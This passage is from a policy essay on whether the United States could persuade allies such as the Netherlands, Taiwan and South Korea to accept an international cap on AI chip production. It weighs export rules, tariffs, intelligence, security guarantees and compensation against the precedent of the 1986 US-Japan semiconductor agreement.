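The price of a common DRAM chip rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988, although such chips normally get cheaper with age. Irwin attributes this mainly to booming demand for computers, but also to the Japanese cuts, which had by then discouraged investment in new capacity. Market analysts estimated that Japanese producers made $1.2 billion in 1988 on the next generation of DRAM alone. Baldwin (1994) concludes in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* that the price floor hurt American industry more than Japanese industry. The floor did not apply inside Japan, so Japanese computer makers could buy chips more cheaply than their foreign competitors.

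The companies that Washington had pressed to make fewer chips therefore profited well from the cuts, at their customers' expense. Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers might likewise find a cap tolerable, but makers of chip equipment would not. In 1985 American equipment makers publicly opposed the US chip industry's complaint because they depended on orders from Japanese companies that were expanding. Under a cap, ASML would also stand to lose orders from chipmakers that would otherwise expand.

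South Korea gained the most. Its share of the DRAM market grew from 3 percent in 1987 to nearly 19 percent in 1991, while Japan's fell from almost 80 percent to 57 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times article *A New Force in Chip Wars*. Higher prices made it easier for Samsung and its Korean rivals to profit from chips. They also had rich parent companies and government support, so they would probably have grown anyway, but more slowly.

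Korean companies could do this partly because they could buy chipmaking equipment from Japan, whose chip output Washington was trying to restrain. An output cap would have the same weakness unless members also withheld equipment from countries outside it. Koopmanschap and Barten include a presumption of denial for such sales among the controls an agreement would need. Dutch consent matters most for this part of a cap.

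### Can export rules limit production?

American rules on foreign-made goods apply when an item moves from one foreign country to another, or when its user or use changes within a foreign country. They do not limit how many chips a company makes. They also would not cover a chip that goes from a Taiwanese fab to a data centre in Texas, because that is an import into the United States. Washington would have to restrict imports to cap those chips, and it would need a domestic law to cap output at fabs in Arizona.

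The export rules would work better on chipmaking machines. The Commerce Department could extend its 2024 equipment rule from China to every foreign destination, remove the exemption for the Netherlands and license a fixed number of EUV machines each year. That would slow the growth of foreign chip production, though fabs could still make whatever they wanted with the machines they already had.

A chipmaking country can reduce its own production by slowing export licences, as MITI did in Japan. Japanese companies sold so many chips abroad that the delays gave them a reason to make fewer. Taiwan could do the same, but only if its government had already agreed to the cap.

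The threat is also hard to believe. Refusing machines to Chinese fabs hurt a rival, but refusing them to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, would hurt Nvidia and every American company that buys from it. In the bargaining condition, the ally's loss if Washington acted would be large, but the chance of Washington acting is small.

### Parts, software and tariffs

Withholding American parts, software and repairs is the only lever from the Dutch case that would directly affect what happens inside a fab. Fabs use American machines for many steps besides lithography, and without spare parts for those machines, output would fall even if the fab exported nothing.

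But like a ban on servicing ASML's machines, this lever is too crude to hold output at an agreed level and makes more sense as a penalty. Companies could also escape it in time by replacing their American suppliers. ASML could not do so in the few years that mattered in the Dutch case, but Scher and colleagues expect that their agreement might have to last for decades.

Tariffs are easier to adjust, and the Trump administration has recently used them to influence where Taiwan's companies build fabs. In January 2026 Washington agreed to cut its tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20 to 15 percent, in a deal under which Taiwan's chip companies would increase financing for their American operations by $500 billion (Bloomberg Government, *US, Taiwan Clinch Deal to Cut Tariffs, Boost Chip Investment*, 2026). Other outlets put the investment at $250 billion, probably because they left out credit guarantees.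 The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wanted to bring 40 percent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States (Kapoor, *US, Taiwan reach trade deal with lower tariffs*, 2026), and threatened 100 percent tariffs on Taiwanese chip companies that did not build there (The Decoder).

The threat of chip tariffs had an effect before Washington carried it out. In May, Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said Washington had no timetable for the tariffs but that the two sides had already agreed on preferential terms (Reuters' *Taiwan says US has no timetable for chip tariffs* (2026)).

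However, the deal rewards Taiwanese companies for building more. While a company is building a fab in the United States, it can import up to 2.5 times the planned capacity tariff-free, according to Fox Business' *US, Taiwan come to $250B 'America First' tariff deal over semiconductors*. Under a cap, Washington would have to reverse that incentive, and Taiwan would give up growth instead of moving some of it abroad.

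Tariffs would be harder to use on the Netherlands than on Taiwan or South Korea, which have no protection comparable to EU membership. The Netherlands belongs to the EU's customs union, so a tariff meant to change Dutch policy would start a dispute with the whole EU, which could respond with its Anti-Coercion Instrument.

### Intelligence and American restraint

In 2019 American officials showed Mark Rutte a classified report on what China might do with chip technology. Such intelligence could persuade an ally to keep a machine from China, but it is much less useful for persuading it to limit the output of fabs in friendly countries. Evidence that China is building up its AI industry could even be an argument for making more chips.

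Intelligence would matter more once an agreement existed. Scher and colleagues want intelligence agencies to help locate existing AI chips and check for secret projects, and want the United States and China each to run their own verification. Few other countries could do this alone. The Dutch or the South Koreans would value a US promise to share the findings, because they would otherwise have to take Washington's word that China was complying. Japan's experience with the CIA in Hong Kong shows that Washington could also use its intelligence to catch allies cheating.

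Setting an example by restricting American companies first would have more effect than it did with ASML. In October 2022 Washington restricted American toolmakers' sales to China, but the US had no advanced lithography industry to restrict. It does have Nvidia, which designs the vast majority of AI chips. Congress could impose a good part of a cap by itself if it limited the number of AI chips that Nvidia and other American companies could order. TSMC would then lose much of its AI business without Taiwan having to decide anything.

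It would not be enough, because TSMC could offer the spare capacity to chip designers elsewhere, and governments that wanted their own AI industries would encourage this. By moving first, the United States would also risk losing its lead. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States alone stopped advancing its AI, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. An American limit is therefore most plausible as an offer that takes effect when others adopt theirs, though this would have less force than the 2022 example.

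### With China or without it

The Dutch were willing to restrict ASML partly because they shared Washington's worry about China. That same worry would be a reason to oppose a cap on only the United States and its allies, because a Dutch minister would have to explain why countries that fear Chinese military AI should respond by having fewer chips themselves.

A moderate ceiling would not hand China the lead at once, because allied fabs make far more advanced AI chips than Chinese ones do. China also could not easily copy South Korea's rise, because it cannot buy EUV machines. But it would have the same incentive South Korea had, since it would get higher prices for every chip it could make and its government would be ready to pay for more fabs. An allied cap might work for a few years while Washington negotiated with Beijing, but it would be hard to defend as a permanent policy.

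The shared worry better supports an allied agreement on who gets advanced chips and how they are used than a cap on output. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", whose members would not use their best AI chips for excessively risky training and would restrict other countries' access to such chips. The agreement would start by giving each advanced chip a unique identity and recording it in a registry. Members would keep their technical lead, and companies could make as many chips as members wanted to buy. Allies could accept this for roughly the reasons the Dutch accepted export controls.

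If China joined a cap, the shared threat would have to be AI itself, and Dutch ministers would want to hear about that threat from their own experts as well as from Washington. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

On the other hand, China's membership would reduce the risk of Chinese retaliation and make refusal much harder. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by both powers to attract nearly all other states, "even if some are reluctant". A Dutch government that refused could not turn to Beijing for customers or support. The Dutch might therefore agree quickly, but that agreement would be even harder to call voluntary than the decisions of 2023 and 2024.

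The levers would also work differently in the two cases, as the table shows.

| Lever | Cap by the US and its allies | Cap that includes China |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on foreign-made goods | Would hold back allied fabs while Chinese ones grew | China could add its own rules, for example on rare earths |
| American parts and software | Cutting off an allied fab would help Chinese rivals | A penalty for breaking limits that bind everyone |
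| Intelligence | Evidence about China argues for more chips | Allies need help checking Chinese fabs |
| Security guarantee | Washington can offer it without asking Beijing | Beijing would oppose a firmer promise to Taiwan |
| American limits first | Give China time to catch up | Easier if both countries start on the same day |

### Protection as payment

Scher and colleagues list security among the benefits that could attract members. The strongest candidates for a security guarantee are places that feel threatened and do not already have one. Taiwan is the clearest example, since the United States has no treaty obligation to defend it. Many Taiwanese also regard their chip industry as a "silicon shield", believing that the world's need for their chips obliges the United States to protect the island. If asked to restrain that industry, Taiwan's government could reasonably want a firm promise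 of defence to replace the protection it might lose.

Lutnick already tried in September 2025 to make American protection depend on Taiwan shifting much of its chipmaking to the United States, as Chung reported in the South China Morning Post. He argued that the United States could not rely on chips from an island under attack, and KEYT quoted him as saying: "if you have 95%, how am I gonna get it to protect you?" He suggested that Taiwan might move half of its chip supply chain in return for "some kind of security guarantee", according to Ars Technica's *Taiwan rejects Trump’s demand to shift 50% of chip manufacturing into US* (2025). Cheng answered that her negotiators had never agreed to such a split.

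Taiwan did agree to large investments three and a half months later, but in return for trade concessions. The January memorandum promises it preferential treatment in any American tariffs on chips and chipmaking equipment, according to the US trade representative's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. The public record doesn't rule out that doubts about American protection made Taiwan more willing to settle, but Taiwan refused the proposal that mentioned protection and accepted one that offered lower tariffs.

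The Netherlands has had an American guarantee through NATO since 1949. To charge for it now, Washington would have to suggest that it might not honour it, and that damages what it is selling. The value of the offer to an ally is:

V × (a − r)

V is what fully reliable protection would be worth, a is the chance that Washington would honour its promise if the ally accepts the cap, and r is the chance if it refuses. Before anyone mentions a cap, suppose the ally puts the chance at 0.9 and values reliable protection at 10. (These numbers are only illustrative.) If Washington says nothing, a and r are both 0.9 and the guarantee buys no concession. If Washington threatens to reconsider and r falls to 0.5, accepting appears to be worth:

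10 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 4

But an ally that hears such a threat will also wonder what Washington will demand next. If a falls to 0.6, accepting is worth only 1, and protection is worth 6 instead of 9 even to an ally that accepts. Europeans have had reason for such doubts since the dispute over Greenland.

Washington could avoid some of this by offering additional military support, such as air defences, more troops or early delivery of weapons. An ally can see these arrive, and offering them does not call the existing promise into question. They would appeal to a Dutch government worried about Russia, but it is less clear that they would be enough to persuade it to accept a cap, given what ASML would lose.

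### What Washington would have to add

Higher prices might compensate chipmakers, as they did Japanese companies after 1986, but equipment makers would need another source of money. A cap that froze output could cost ASML roughly $15–20 billion a year in sales, while the Beethoven package offered €2.51 billion over several years. One possible source is a levy on the chips whose price the cap raises. A 5 percent levy on $300 billion of AI chip sales would bring in $15 billion a year. A lower levy might be enough, because ASML's lost profit would be smaller than its lost sales. Chip buyers, most of them large technology companies, would then pay for the restriction instead of Dutch taxpayers.

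American companies might have a better claim to compensation than ASML. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could move privately owned AI chips into monitored data centres by using its constitutional power to take property for public purposes, which requires it to pay the owners. Nothing in American law would oblige the government to pay ASML for machines the company never sold, so the agreement itself would have to provide for that.

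Equal limits matter too. The 1986 agreement's sentence about production capacity applied to both countries, but its price monitoring applied only to Japanese exports. A better model is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for setting limits below existing levels. The United States and other naval powers scrapped dozens of their own large warships under it. Dividing up the total would be the difficult part for chips. If governments set each country's share by current output, Taiwan would keep its dominance and the United States would have to abandon its plan to move 40 percent of Taiwan's supply chain to America. If they left room for American fabs to grow, Taiwan's output would have to shrink, and the cap would look like American industrial policy.

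Allies would also want a vote. The Dutch accepted controls on two older ASML models in 2024 partly to regain control of the licensing decisions. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China could each veto important changes to the rules, while other countries might only be invited to join the debate and see sensitive information. The draft calls for a small council so that it can act quickly. One compromise would give the Netherlands and Japan a vote on equipment, and Taiwan and South Korea a vote on production limits. Taiwan would need a special arrangement, since Beijing is unlikely to let it sign as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, without belonging to the underlying treaty.

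Finally, allies would need some assurance that the United States would keep its side of the deal. Under the 1986 agreement, it kept the right to open new dumping cases, and it announced retaliation less than seven months after signing. The Dutch had a similar experience when new US requests followed their January 2023 agreement. An act of Congress, like those that carry out the treaties on chemical weapons and the ozone layer, would be harder to reverse than a Commerce Department rule. But Congress can also change its mind, as the Dutch have seen with the MATCH Act.

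*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that shared export controls are difficult to protect against a country that later decides to break the agreement. An ally could reduce that risk by making its own obligations depend on continued payment. For example, Washington might pay a year in advance, and the Dutch could resume normal licensing if the money stopped or if American fabs exceeded their share. ASML would have to keep enough staff and suppliers to raise production again, and paying for that idle capacity would add to the cost of the cap. The idle capacity would also worry the cap's supporters, because it would let the world expand chip production quickly if the agreement collapsed.
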